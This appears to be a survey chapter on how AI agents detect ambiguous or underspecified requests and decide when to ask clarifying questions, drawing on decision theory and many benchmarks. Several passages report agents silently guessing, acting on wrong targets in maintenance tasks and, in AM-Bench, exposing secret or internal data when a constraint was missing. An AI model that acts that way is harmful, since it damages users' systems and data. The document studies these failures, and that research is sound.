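# Asking clarifying questions when a user's request is ambiguous

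## When an agent must guess, ask or look it up

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user to learn which of several possible results the user wants. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or querying databases. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for such questions with the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list."

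At least four short programs satisfy that request. One returns true or false. Another returns the item's position, or an empty value if the item is missing. A third, shorter program also returns the position but halts with an error if the item is missing. A fourth returns the positions of every match. If a user who needs a position gets the true-or-false version, their other code might use the wrong item without raising an error, because Python, the language of the example, also treats "true" as the number 1. Kobalczyk and colleagues list three questions that would help to tell the programs apart: whether the function should return a position or a yes or no, how it should treat repeated items, and what it should do when the item is missing.

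Each of the four programs is an interpretation, meaning one concrete outcome, program or plan that is consistent with what the user said. A request is underspecified when it does not settle, even with the available context, which interpretation the user wants. Kobalczyk and colleagues express this with two sets: H, all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H*, the solutions the user would accept. The request is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution. So if the user would be happy with any of the four programs, the request is not ambiguous, even though all four fit it.

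*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes linguistic ambiguity, where an expression has several meanings, from underspecification, where the query and its context together do not determine the actions the user intends. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one context and clear in another. The list-search request could mean any of four programs in an empty project, but it leaves little doubt about which one the user wants in a project where a dozen search functions all return a position or an empty value.

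### Belief and entropy

An agent is rarely certain which interpretation of a request is right, but it can rate some as more likely than others. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the interpretations, which add up to 1. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtain a belief by prompting a language model to write down a probability for each candidate intent, and they prompt it again after the user answers a question. Kobalczyk and colleagues are warier of a model's own preferences, which may not match the individual user's, and treat all solutions that meet the requirements as equally likely.

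Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For an interpretation with probability p, take log₂(1/p), which is 1 for a probability of one half, 2 for a quarter, 3 for an eighth. Then average these numbers over all the interpretations, weighting each by its own probability:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Entropy is measured in bits. If the four list-search programs are equally likely, each has probability 0.25 and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the entropy is 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions can remove that much uncertainty if each halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose the agent has read the project's other search functions and assigns a probability of 97% to one program and 1% to each of the other three. The likely program contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04, and each unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07, so the total is roughly 0.24 bits. Entropy reaches zero only when one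 interpretation is certain.

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty, which may be a poor guide to whether the request is ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model can produce widely differing solutions to a clear problem because the problem is too hard for it or because it makes things up. A model can also settle confidently on one reading of a request that permits several. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. A 3% chance of returning the wrong kind of value from a small function is a nuisance, while a 3% chance of deleting the wrong database may be intolerable, yet the entropy is the same. Some methods rank questions by expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy an answer would bring. Others take the stakes into account by ranking questions by value of information, which is the average improvement in the final result.

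### The agent's options

When a request is missing information, an agent can guess and continue without telling the user, or state its guess so the user can object. It can also search files, databases or the web for the missing information, or ask the user.

Models differ in how they handle missing information. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and classified how each run dealt with it. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller variants, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without asking or telling the user. If an agent silently assumes that the user has a car, a user without one might book accommodation around the travel plan before discovering that it depends on driving. The classification also includes mixed behaviour, such as giving a provisional answer and asking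 at the same time, and a less noticeable failure in which the agent leaves out the part of the task that depends on the missing fact.

Stating an assumption makes it easier to catch but does not make the guess any better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from the queries they gave to three deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead, and in three of four conditions those reports lost more quality than reports where the agent showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent overlooks may be mild ones that it can fill plausibly, while the gaps it notices are the serious ones, so this result does not show that stating assumptions does harm.

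An agent can spare the user a question by looking up the answer, if it has access to it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks what "later" means, which only the customer knows, but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalls. Another agent retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. A third agent succeeds by asking the customer what "later" means and looking up the rest.

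Li and colleagues also sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, by where the missing information could be found. It was in the outside world, such as the state of a booking or the airline's rules, in 89.1% of events, and with the user in 10.9%. This split is probably due in large part to the setting, since a customer-service agent works with a full database and a written policy. Someone requesting new software may know far more that isn't recorded in any file.

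An agent can learn an unstated preference only by asking, but current agents seldom ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users with different personas, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something already in the request and 23% had no bearing on any requirement. Asking can also cause a task to fail. In one case, the agent completed the original request when it did not ask a question. When it asked which year the user meant, all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website's data was for 2024, and all four runs failed.

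An agent can stop without asking a question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that maintain running software systems, counts clarification, refusal, deferral and empty output separately. All four prevent a wrong action, but a clarifying question also lets the user supply what is missing.

### The parts of a system that asks

A system that asks clarifying questions has to do six things, whether or not its designers build a separate component for each:

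1. Detect that the request permits more than one interpretation. For the list-search request, the agent might write several programs and find that they behave differently.
2. Generate candidate questions, such as whether to return a position or a yes or no.
3. Score the candidates by how much their answers would help. A question about the name of the function would score poorly, because its answer would not separate the four programs.
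4. Decide whether the best candidate is worth the interruption, or whether to act or look something up instead.
5. Ask, in a form that the user can understand and answer.
6. Use the answer to revise the belief, and then the work. If the four programs were equally likely and the user wants positions, the true-or-false program drops out and the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.58.

The method of Kobalczyk and colleagues follows this outline closely. The model samples a set of candidate solutions and a set of candidate questions. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one, picks the question with the best score, and adds the user's reply to the problem statement. It can then repeat the process with fewer solutions left. Dong and colleagues give their agent an explicit rule for when to stop asking. The agent receives a request such as "book a flight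 to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the customer's tolerance for layovers. For each candidate question, it simulates possible replies and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. If no question would improve the choice enough to justify asking it, the agent commits to an action.

Other designs do most of the work in one prompt. The clarifying model in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reads the dialogue and returns either "NO", or "YES" with a single question about the user's intent. Its instructions forbid questions about data that the tools can retrieve. This is simple to run, but detection, scoring and the decision to ask all happen in one step, so a developer who sees a bad question cannot easily tell which of them went wrong.

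### Earlier work

Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966, a branch of decision theory, defines the value of information as the improvement it brings to the decision that follows. Information that could not change the decision is therefore worth nothing. An investor who will sell a share whatever a report contains should pay nothing to read it. Likewise, an agent that would write the same program whatever the user answered has no reason to ask.

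In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to software assistants. His system, LookOut, read the email that a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. Expected utility here is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

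p × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user does not)

with matching sums for asking and for doing nothing. The result is two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing the right thing unprompted is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 in either case because it costs the user a moment. Acting then has an expected utility of p and doing nothing has 1 − p. LookOut should stay idle when p is below 0.2, act when p is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.5 it disappears, and the system should never ask.

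Horvitz also described how an agent can do less of a task to avoid both asking a question and making a bad guess. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to finish.

LookOut offered one service and could ask about little else. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied how to choose among many possible questions. They collected 77,097 posts from three technical StackExchange forums, each with a clarifying question from another reader and the original poster's answer. In their main example, someone wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of the wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether the person has one exact version and processor type is too narrow, because the helper would learn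 almost nothing from a "no".

Their model scored a question q about a post p by summing over the possible answers a:

value of q = Σ P(a given p and q) × U(p with a added)

P is the probability of receiving that answer, and U is a learned estimate of how complete the post would be with the answer in it. For each post, the model ranked ten questions, which included the original question and others that readers had asked about similar posts. Rao and Daumé hired ten experts to judge 500 posts, two to a post. At least one expert had marked the model's top question as best in 27.7% of cases, against 17.5% for a random order and 25.2% for a comparable neural network without the sum over answers. When they removed the original question from the list, the neural models no longer differed significantly. The gain was real but small, and the experts seldom agreed on a single best question, though they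 agreed much better on which questions were reasonable.

### Long sequences of actions

Mistakes did little harm in these earlier systems. A LookOut user could close an unwanted calendar window, and a poor question on a forum wasted a few seconds of a reader's time. Agents now take tens or hundreds of actions on one request, and each action may build on the last. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that takes 30 actions on a table for a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work. They call the share of actions that already depend on the missing fact the agent's commitment to it. As commitment grows, an answer helps less, because the agent cannot undo the actions it has already taken.

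A long task also gives the agent more chances to find things out for itself. If it asks a question at the start, it may ask about something it could have learned from the next file, so it has to choose when to ask as well as what to ask. Developers often give the agent a tool for asking the user, alongside its tools for searching and editing, and the agent then has to choose at every step whether to act, search or ask.

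An agent's wrong guess can also have consequences outside the conversation. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests five agent configurations, on OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, with 69 families of maintenance tasks built from real incidents. The tasks vary in how clearly the instruction states the intent and identifies the target, and in how much damage an error could do. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction was ambiguous about it, and signs that an error would do serious damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

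## What requests leave out, and which gaps agents notice

A request can fail to settle the outcome because its words allow several readings, because something is missing, or because its parts conflict. Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, built an early test of all three for code. They took the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval, a standard coding test, and edited each by hand. One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and includes two worked examples. Their edits turned it into three faulty requests:

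- **Ambiguous:** the function should increment the elements "by a number".
- **Incomplete:** the description breaks off after the word "incremented", and the examples are gone.
- **Contradictory:** the description asks for an increment of 1, but the examples add 2.

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguity as Kobalczyk and colleagues do, by comparing H, the solutions that fit the request, with H*, those the user would accept. A request is incomplete if adding a missing requirement would shrink H to H*, so every incomplete request is also ambiguous. A request is contradictory if no program can meet all its requirements, which leaves H empty. An agent that looks for ambiguity by comparing valid programs would then have none to compare, so it has to spot the conflict and ask which requirement holds.

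Wu and Fard found that rewording a problem often failed to make it ambiguous, because the examples and the function's name still revealed the answer. One reworded problem says "by a number", for instance, but its examples still add 1. Wu and Fard therefore often added a wrong alternative, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". The 2024 models wrote code instead of asking in more than 60% of responses. They asked more questions about incomplete problems than about ambiguous or contradictory ones.

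### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

Gaps also differ in what kind of information is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined why agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks when information was absent, and settled on four kinds of missing information, which they call dimensions.

| Missing | Example request | What the agent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | Which summary, for whom and how long |
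| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

The kinds may also differ in how quickly an answer loses its value as the work proceeds, which affects when an agent should ask.

### Whether the gap does harm

Deleting a phrase does not always deprive the agent of anything. In one office task, the user wants the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. Pu and colleagues deleted the instruction to calculate earnings, but the shortened request still asks for a spreadsheet called "april-payroll.xlsx" with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". Most readers could work out the rest. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each shortened request to see what the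 gap did. They built their variants in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, splits a complete request into separate pieces of information and labels each with its dimension. It also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1: criticality, for how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability, for how easily an agent could recover the right one. Priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
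2. The model deletes one or two pieces and smooths the wording.
3. Agents attempt the shortened request several times. Pu and colleagues compare the end states, meaning which of the task's checkpoints each run passed.

The trials sort the gaps by consequence:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails. A request that omits a required file name could have this effect.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeed, and the end states differ. "List top customers" would be divergent if some runs ranked customers by revenue, as the user wanted, and others by number of orders.
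- **Benign:** the runs reliably succeed. The sample record for this class is a request for a job description that no longer mentions that the job is for a new graduate in software engineering.
- **New task:** every run reaches the same result, which is valid for the shortened request but is not what the user wanted. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users".

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks, which made up 18 of the 233 candidates from the office tasks. This keeps the scoring clean, but it also removes gaps that an agent has almost no chance of noticing, because a request for all users, for example, looks complete.

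The final 285 variants come from three existing benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to large software projects; and 85 from TheAgentCompany, the source of the office tasks. Of these variants, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose these proportions, which therefore do not indicate how often gaps in users' own requests do harm.

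The table gives the results on MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs completed it. The first figure in each pair is for agents that could not ask questions, and the second is for agents that could question a simulated user who knew the full request.

| Model | Runs that asked | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 14% → 70% | 73% → 77% | 90% → 100% |
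| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 8% → 64% | 57% → 70% | 90% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 8% → 52% | 77% → 87% | 95% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 8% → 52% | 67% → 67% | 100% → 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 14% → 76% | 53% → 63% | 95% → 85% |

Questions helped mainly where the gap was critical. The models asked much less on SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro in 12% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 still asked in 81%, but it also often asked about benign gaps. In a separate comparison on the office tasks, it asked in 58% of runs with a benign gap, compared with 74% with an outcome-critical gap and 73% with a divergent one. All these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the agents' instructions warned them that the task might be missing critical information.

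The type of missing information that hurt success most depended on the task. On MCP-Atlas, without asking questions, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 42% of variants with a missing goal, 37% with a missing constraint, 41% with a missing input and 92% with missing context, though only about a dozen variants were missing context. On SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals did the most harm. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 64% of those variants, compared with 82% for missing constraints and 91% for missing inputs.

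### Which gaps prompt a question

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on which gaps agents notice without a warning. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the ambiguous goal is a "suitable summary" of the file, while the version with no goal only names the file. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs in which nobody answered the agents' questions.

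Their categories differ from those of Pu and colleagues. Context includes the inputs, and constraints are mainly rules about what the agent may access or change.

| Request | Runs that asked | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
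| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When a request leaves out the goal, the agent has little to work on. In one run, the agent inspected a shared folder's access policy, then asked which permissions to set and what final action to take. Agents can carry on when a constraint is missing, and they completed the task about as often as with the full request. With the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 84% of runs with a missing constraint completed the task but exposed secret or internal data.

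The success rate of zero is harsh because the graders enforced a rule the agent had never seen. Users don't want to be asked about every prohibition they might have forgotten to mention, but an agent could reasonably ask before opening a store of secrets that the task doesn't need.

Agents rarely asked about constraints, but these questions were potentially useful. Huang and colleagues estimated their value by using each agent's average result on the complete request as the outcome of the runs in which it asked a question. By this estimate, full information would have turned failure into success in about 65% of the asking runs with a missing constraint. But those runs accounted for only 4% of the failures that full information could have repaired, compared with 37% when the goal was missing. Agents also asked more often in one harness, NullClaw (26.6% of underspecified runs), than in the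 other three (8.5% to 10.7%).

Huang and colleagues found that agents asked more questions about goals and context when these were missing than when they were ambiguous. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages an agent to guess confidently, while a deletion may leave a gap it can notice. In one spreadsheet task, they either deleted the colour of the header cells or replaced it with "a specific shade of blue". Across the 233 office variants, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of those with deletions and only 19.2% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the asking rates Huang and colleagues found for constraints. Huang and colleagues' agents also succeeded less often when details were missing than when they were ambiguous, perhaps because the agents had less information to work with and no one answered their questions.

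### Missing details in programming problems

A programming problem can have a clear goal and still lack a detail that changes the output. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 419 such problems, made from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems with hidden tests. Two doctoral students deleted details from complete problem statements without adding or rewriting anything. They left one gap in 199 problems, two in 169 and three in 51. For each gap, they wrote one key question and took its answer from the deleted text.

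The model under test must either write the program or ask exactly one question. A second model, GPT-4o, decides whether the question matches a key question. If it does, the tested model receives the answer. If not, it is told that point is not ambiguous. It can then ask again or write the program.

Fang and colleagues sort the gaps into ten types. Five are undefined terms (what "#" stands for in a grid), unclear behaviour (whether to change a list or return a new one), edge cases (what to return when there is no solution), indices and ranges (whether to count from 0 or 1) and output format (whether each answer goes on its own line). The other five types show how unevenly the models perform. A hit means the model asked the key question. All five models ran without extended reasoning.

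| Type of gap | Example question | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places? | 100% for three models |
| Units | Seconds or minutes? | 66.7% for three models |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element active? | At most 16.7% |
| Comparison rules | How should ties be broken? | At most 12.5% |
| Ordering and atomicity | Are the updates simultaneous? | 0% for three models |

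Three models did well on precision and units: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Qwen3-235B scored zero on both. Rates such as 100%, 66.7% and 12.5% suggest that some types contain only a few cases, so the contrast between types is more reliable than any single figure.

Some of the gaps may not be real, because the rest of the request can supply the missing information. In one problem, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and handles at most 100 requests to add or remove a card. Fang and colleagues deleted the statement that the stack always has at least one card before a removal. This still follows from the remaining numbers, so the model had no need to ask about it. The model didn't ask, but it misread the problem and started with an empty stack, and its program crashed.

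Models rarely found more than one gap. With a single gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the key question in 30% of problems. With two gaps, the best result for finding both was 8%, and with three gaps almost no run found them all. To score the questions, Fang and colleagues divide a model's discounted hits by those of an ideal questioner:

score = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ ideal sum

Here hᵢ is 1 if the i-th question is a new key question and 0 otherwise. Suppose a problem has two gaps, and the model asks a useless question and then a key one. Its sum is 1/log₂3, or 0.63. The ideal sum, from two key questions, is 1 + 0.63, so the score is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. The ideal sum counts only as many turns as the model used, so a model that asks one key question and then stops scores 1, even with the other gap still open. Fang and colleagues use a separate measure to penalise stopping too early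 or too late.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average score, 0.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 0.12 with extended reasoning. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems but only 41.1% of the incomplete ones, even though it could ask clarifying questions.

### Words with more than one reading

Deletion misses cases in which every detail seems to be present but the wording has two senses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote 1,304 Python tasks in four ways each, which gave 5,216 variants:

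- **Lexical:** a word has two senses. Keep the strings that contain a "pattern", which could be literal text or a search expression.
- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows two readings. "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" could be the sorted or the original list.
- **Semantic:** a phrase has two senses. "Remove duplicate occurrences", which could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or none.
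- **Vagueness:** a detail is absent. "Return the product of the digits", when the user wants only the odd digits.

A language model wrote the variants and a second prompt screened them. People then spent more than 246 hours checking 1,312 of them. The six models tested date from 2023 to January 2025. On average, the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt fell by 7.2 percentage points. On the HumanEval tasks, vagueness lowered the scores of five of the six models more than the other categories did. On the checked tasks from BigCodeBench, another coding test, GPT-4 lost about 29 points in each of the four categories, while no other model lost much more than 10. Such a uniform drop may have a cause other than the wording, and it inflates the average.

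Yang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each task was ambiguous. On the HumanEval tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged between 94% and 99% of the ambiguous versions, depending on the category, but only about 50% of the tasks it flagged were ambiguous. Each ambiguous version had one clear original, so Claude 3.5 must have flagged about 94% of the clear tasks too. When models did flag an ambiguous task, they often failed to identify the phrase that made it ambiguous. A model's "yes" therefore doesn't show that it noticed the gap.

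### Gaps with a plausible default

Together, the experiments show that agents ask more often about a missing goal than a missing constraint, and more often about units and decimal places than about ties and the order of updates. The reason is less certain, but a likely one is that some gaps stop the work or leave an obvious blank, while others have a default that the agent adopts without considering alternatives. For example, an agent that hasn't been told the budget can still book a cheap flight, and a sorting function breaks ties somehow even if its author never thought about them.

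This explanation doesn't fit decimal places well, because two places would be a natural default. Perhaps models ask about them because problem statements usually specify them, so the omission is easy to notice. An experiment to settle this would have to remove the same kind of information from many tasks and vary only how plausible the default is. Pu and colleagues' guessability score comes close to measuring that plausibility, but it rates whether an agent can recover the right value, and a wrong value can seem just as plausible.

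### Deleted text and real omissions

These benchmarks delete a phrase from a complete request, so they may not resemble the requests people actually write. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening messages that developers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a test built from reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the developers' messages, 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with a small extra such as a link. A typical one might read, "this crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark statements were as bare.

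The developers mostly left out whole categories of information, which researchers can imitate by deleting information from requests. Kim and colleagues did this for 381 tasks, matching the mix of information in the real messages, and the share of tasks that seven models solved fell by 6.4 points on average. For bug fixes, removing the desired behaviour lowered the share that four models solved by 8.0 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system and other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. A casual style had no consistent effect. These results support using deletion to measure how much missing information hurts performance, at least in coding and for the mid-range models Kim and colleagues tested.

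Evidence from other work is limited. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. The researchers' first queries often left out the scope, specific terms, and preferences about the form or content of the answer. About 21% of these queries lacked more than one of these, while 53% of the problems Fang and colleagues used have two or three gaps.

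The objection is stronger when applied to the wording and to the choice of what to delete. After Pu and colleagues delete one piece of information, the spreadsheet request reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which few people would write and which might alert an agent that something is missing. Their method also favours deleting information that is critical and hard to guess, while a real user may leave something out because the project's files make it obvious. Ambig-SWE, which alters GitHub issues to resemble users' requests, also starts from complete text. In such benchmarks the missing answer already exists, because the researchers started with it. But a developer who writes "fix it" may not yet have decided what the program should do with empty input, and might first think about it when the agent asks.

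## Detecting ambiguity from the model's own judgement

An agent has only the request and its context, so unlike researchers who delete a detail from a benchmark request, it needs some way to detect that the detail is missing. The simplest detectors ask the agent's own language model a question, or read the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Another kind runs after the agent proposes an action and checks where each value in the action came from.

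| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The request, often with labelled examples | The model judges whether the request is ambiguous | Yes or no, or a score | Flags clear requests or misses real gaps |
| Stated confidence | The request and a proposed answer | The model writes down how sure it is | Ask if the number is below a cut-off | The number does not match how often the model is right |
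| Entropy | A belief over listed interpretations | Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) | Ask if the entropy is above a cut-off | The list repeats or omits an interpretation |
| Conformal prediction | A belief, plus past cases with known answers | The past cases set a cut-off for each option | Ask unless exactly one option remains | New requests differ from the past cases |
| Tracing | A planned action, the request and the history | A search for the source of each value | Allow the action, or stop and ask | A value has a source but is still the wrong one |

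### Asking whether the request is ambiguous

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) is an early example of directly prompting a model to judge ambiguity, using a model from the GPT-3 family to answer trivia questions. The prompt listed several questions, each labelled as ambiguous ("Where is the multinational corporation based?") or not ("In which city were Rotary Clubs set up in 1905?"). The new question came last, without a label, and the ambiguity score was the probability that the model's next word would be "True". If the question counted as ambiguous, a second prompt had the model write a clarifying question.

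Kuhn and colleagues tested this on 200 trivia questions, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. They made the ambiguous versions by replacing a name or noun with something vaguer, as in "Where in England was she born?" A correct answer scored 1, or 0.8 if the model had first asked an unnecessary question. The model averaged 34% by default and 38% when told to ask about ambiguous questions. It reached 48% when it always asked and 54% with the detector. Without the penalty for unnecessary questions, always asking scored 53.5% and the detector 54.8%, so the detector's main benefit was avoiding unnecessary questions.

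The model could therefore recognise an ambiguous question, but it rarely asked about one, even when told to. Kuhn and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions. Their test was also easy, since a "she" that could refer to anyone is hard to miss. The labelled examples also set the standard for what counts as ambiguous. A version of the prompt for search queries labelled "Find condos in Florida" as ambiguous, although a search engine could reasonably list some.

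Later models have erred in both directions. Claude 3.5, as described above, flagged nearly all clear programming tasks as ambiguous. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, found that newer models often missed ambiguity on ClarifyCodeBench, which includes 80 complete programming problems alongside the 419 incomplete ones. When the prompt let GPT-5.5 either ask a question or write the program, 59% of its questions matched a real gap in the problem, but they covered only 15% of the gaps.

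When Fang and colleagues had the models repeatedly list candidate questions, about four rounds produced most of the questions that mattered, along with many that didn't. Deciding which to ask was harder. *CONTRA* therefore has the model check whether the request already answers each candidate question. The model may count a question as answered only if it can cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. With GPT-5-mini, removing this check lowered the share of useful questions from 36% to 26%. The citation also gives developers something to verify.

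A developer can also train a separate model to detect ambiguity. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which a fine-tuned classifier labels each request as clear or unclear. The assistant generates code for clear requests and sends unclear ones to a second model, which writes a clarifying question. Such a classifier's judgements depend on its training labels, much as a prompted model's judgements depend on the examples in its prompt.

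### Confidence and entropy thresholds

The model can also state how confident it is in its reading of the request, rather than answering yes or no, and the agent asks a clarifying question if the number falls below a cut-off. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 70% of the cases where it states 70%. If it is right in only 60% of the cases where it states 90%, an agent with a cut-off of 80% would act on all of those requests without asking and get 40% of them wrong.

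*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) tested a cruder form of self-report on a simulated robot arm. The model that planned the arm's moves output "certain" or "uncertain", and the robot asked for help when the output was "uncertain". This method compared well with others at some success rates, but it gave the developer no setting to adjust if the robot made too many mistakes.

A system can also detect ambiguity from the model's internal probabilities instead of from what the model writes about itself. The probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide because it depends heavily on the sentence's length. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. The model wrote four different plans, labelled A to D, and the system added E, "an option not listed here". The system then took the probability of each letter as the model's next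 token as a measure of the model's confidence in that option.

The list-search request fits this format because it has four known interpretations. The table gives invented beliefs for an empty project and for a project whose other search functions all return a position or an empty value.

| Option | Empty project | Project with similar functions |
|---|---|---|
| A. Return true or false | 0.05 | 0.03 |
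| B. Return the position, or an empty value if the item is missing | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| C. Return the position, or halt with an error | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| D. Return the positions of every match | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| E. Something else | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 1.8 bits | 1.1 bits |

With a cut-off of 1.5 bits, the agent would ask in the empty project and write program B in the other. But the entropy depends on how the model lists the interpretations. Two equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 1 bit. If the model lists one of them twice in different words, at 25% each, the entropy rises to 1.5 bits although the request is the same. An interpretation missing from the list adds nothing to the entropy, so the entropy can be close to zero even when the right interpretation is missing. Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem when they estimated probabilities by running 20 prompts with different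 examples. In some cases the model never chose the right option, so that option's estimated probability was zero.

The developer also cannot tell from a cut-off of 1.5 bits how often the agent will be wrong, so they have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses the cut-off from past cases, so that the options above it include the right one at a rate the developer sets in advance. Suppose a developer has nine past requests and has recorded the right option for each. The model gave those right options probabilities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. The procedure has four steps:

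1. Subtract each probability from 1. The results run from 0.08 for the first request to 0.88 for the last, and a high number means that the model did badly.
2. Choose how often the kept options must include the right one, here 80%. Multiply this by the number of past requests plus one, and round up if necessary: 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the eighth-smallest result, 0.70. The cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
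4. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If exactly one remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

In general, with N past cases and an accepted failure rate of ε, step 3 takes the k-th smallest result, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

In the empty project, options B (0.46) and C (0.34) remain, so the agent asks whether the function should return an empty value or stop with an error when the item is missing. In the project with similar functions, only B remains, so the agent writes it. If the developer wants 90% instead of 80%, step 3 takes the ninth result, 0.88, and the cut-off falls to 0.12. Option C, at 0.14 in the second project, now remains there too, so the agent asks in both projects. The agent also asks if the model spreads probability so evenly that no option is above the cut-off.

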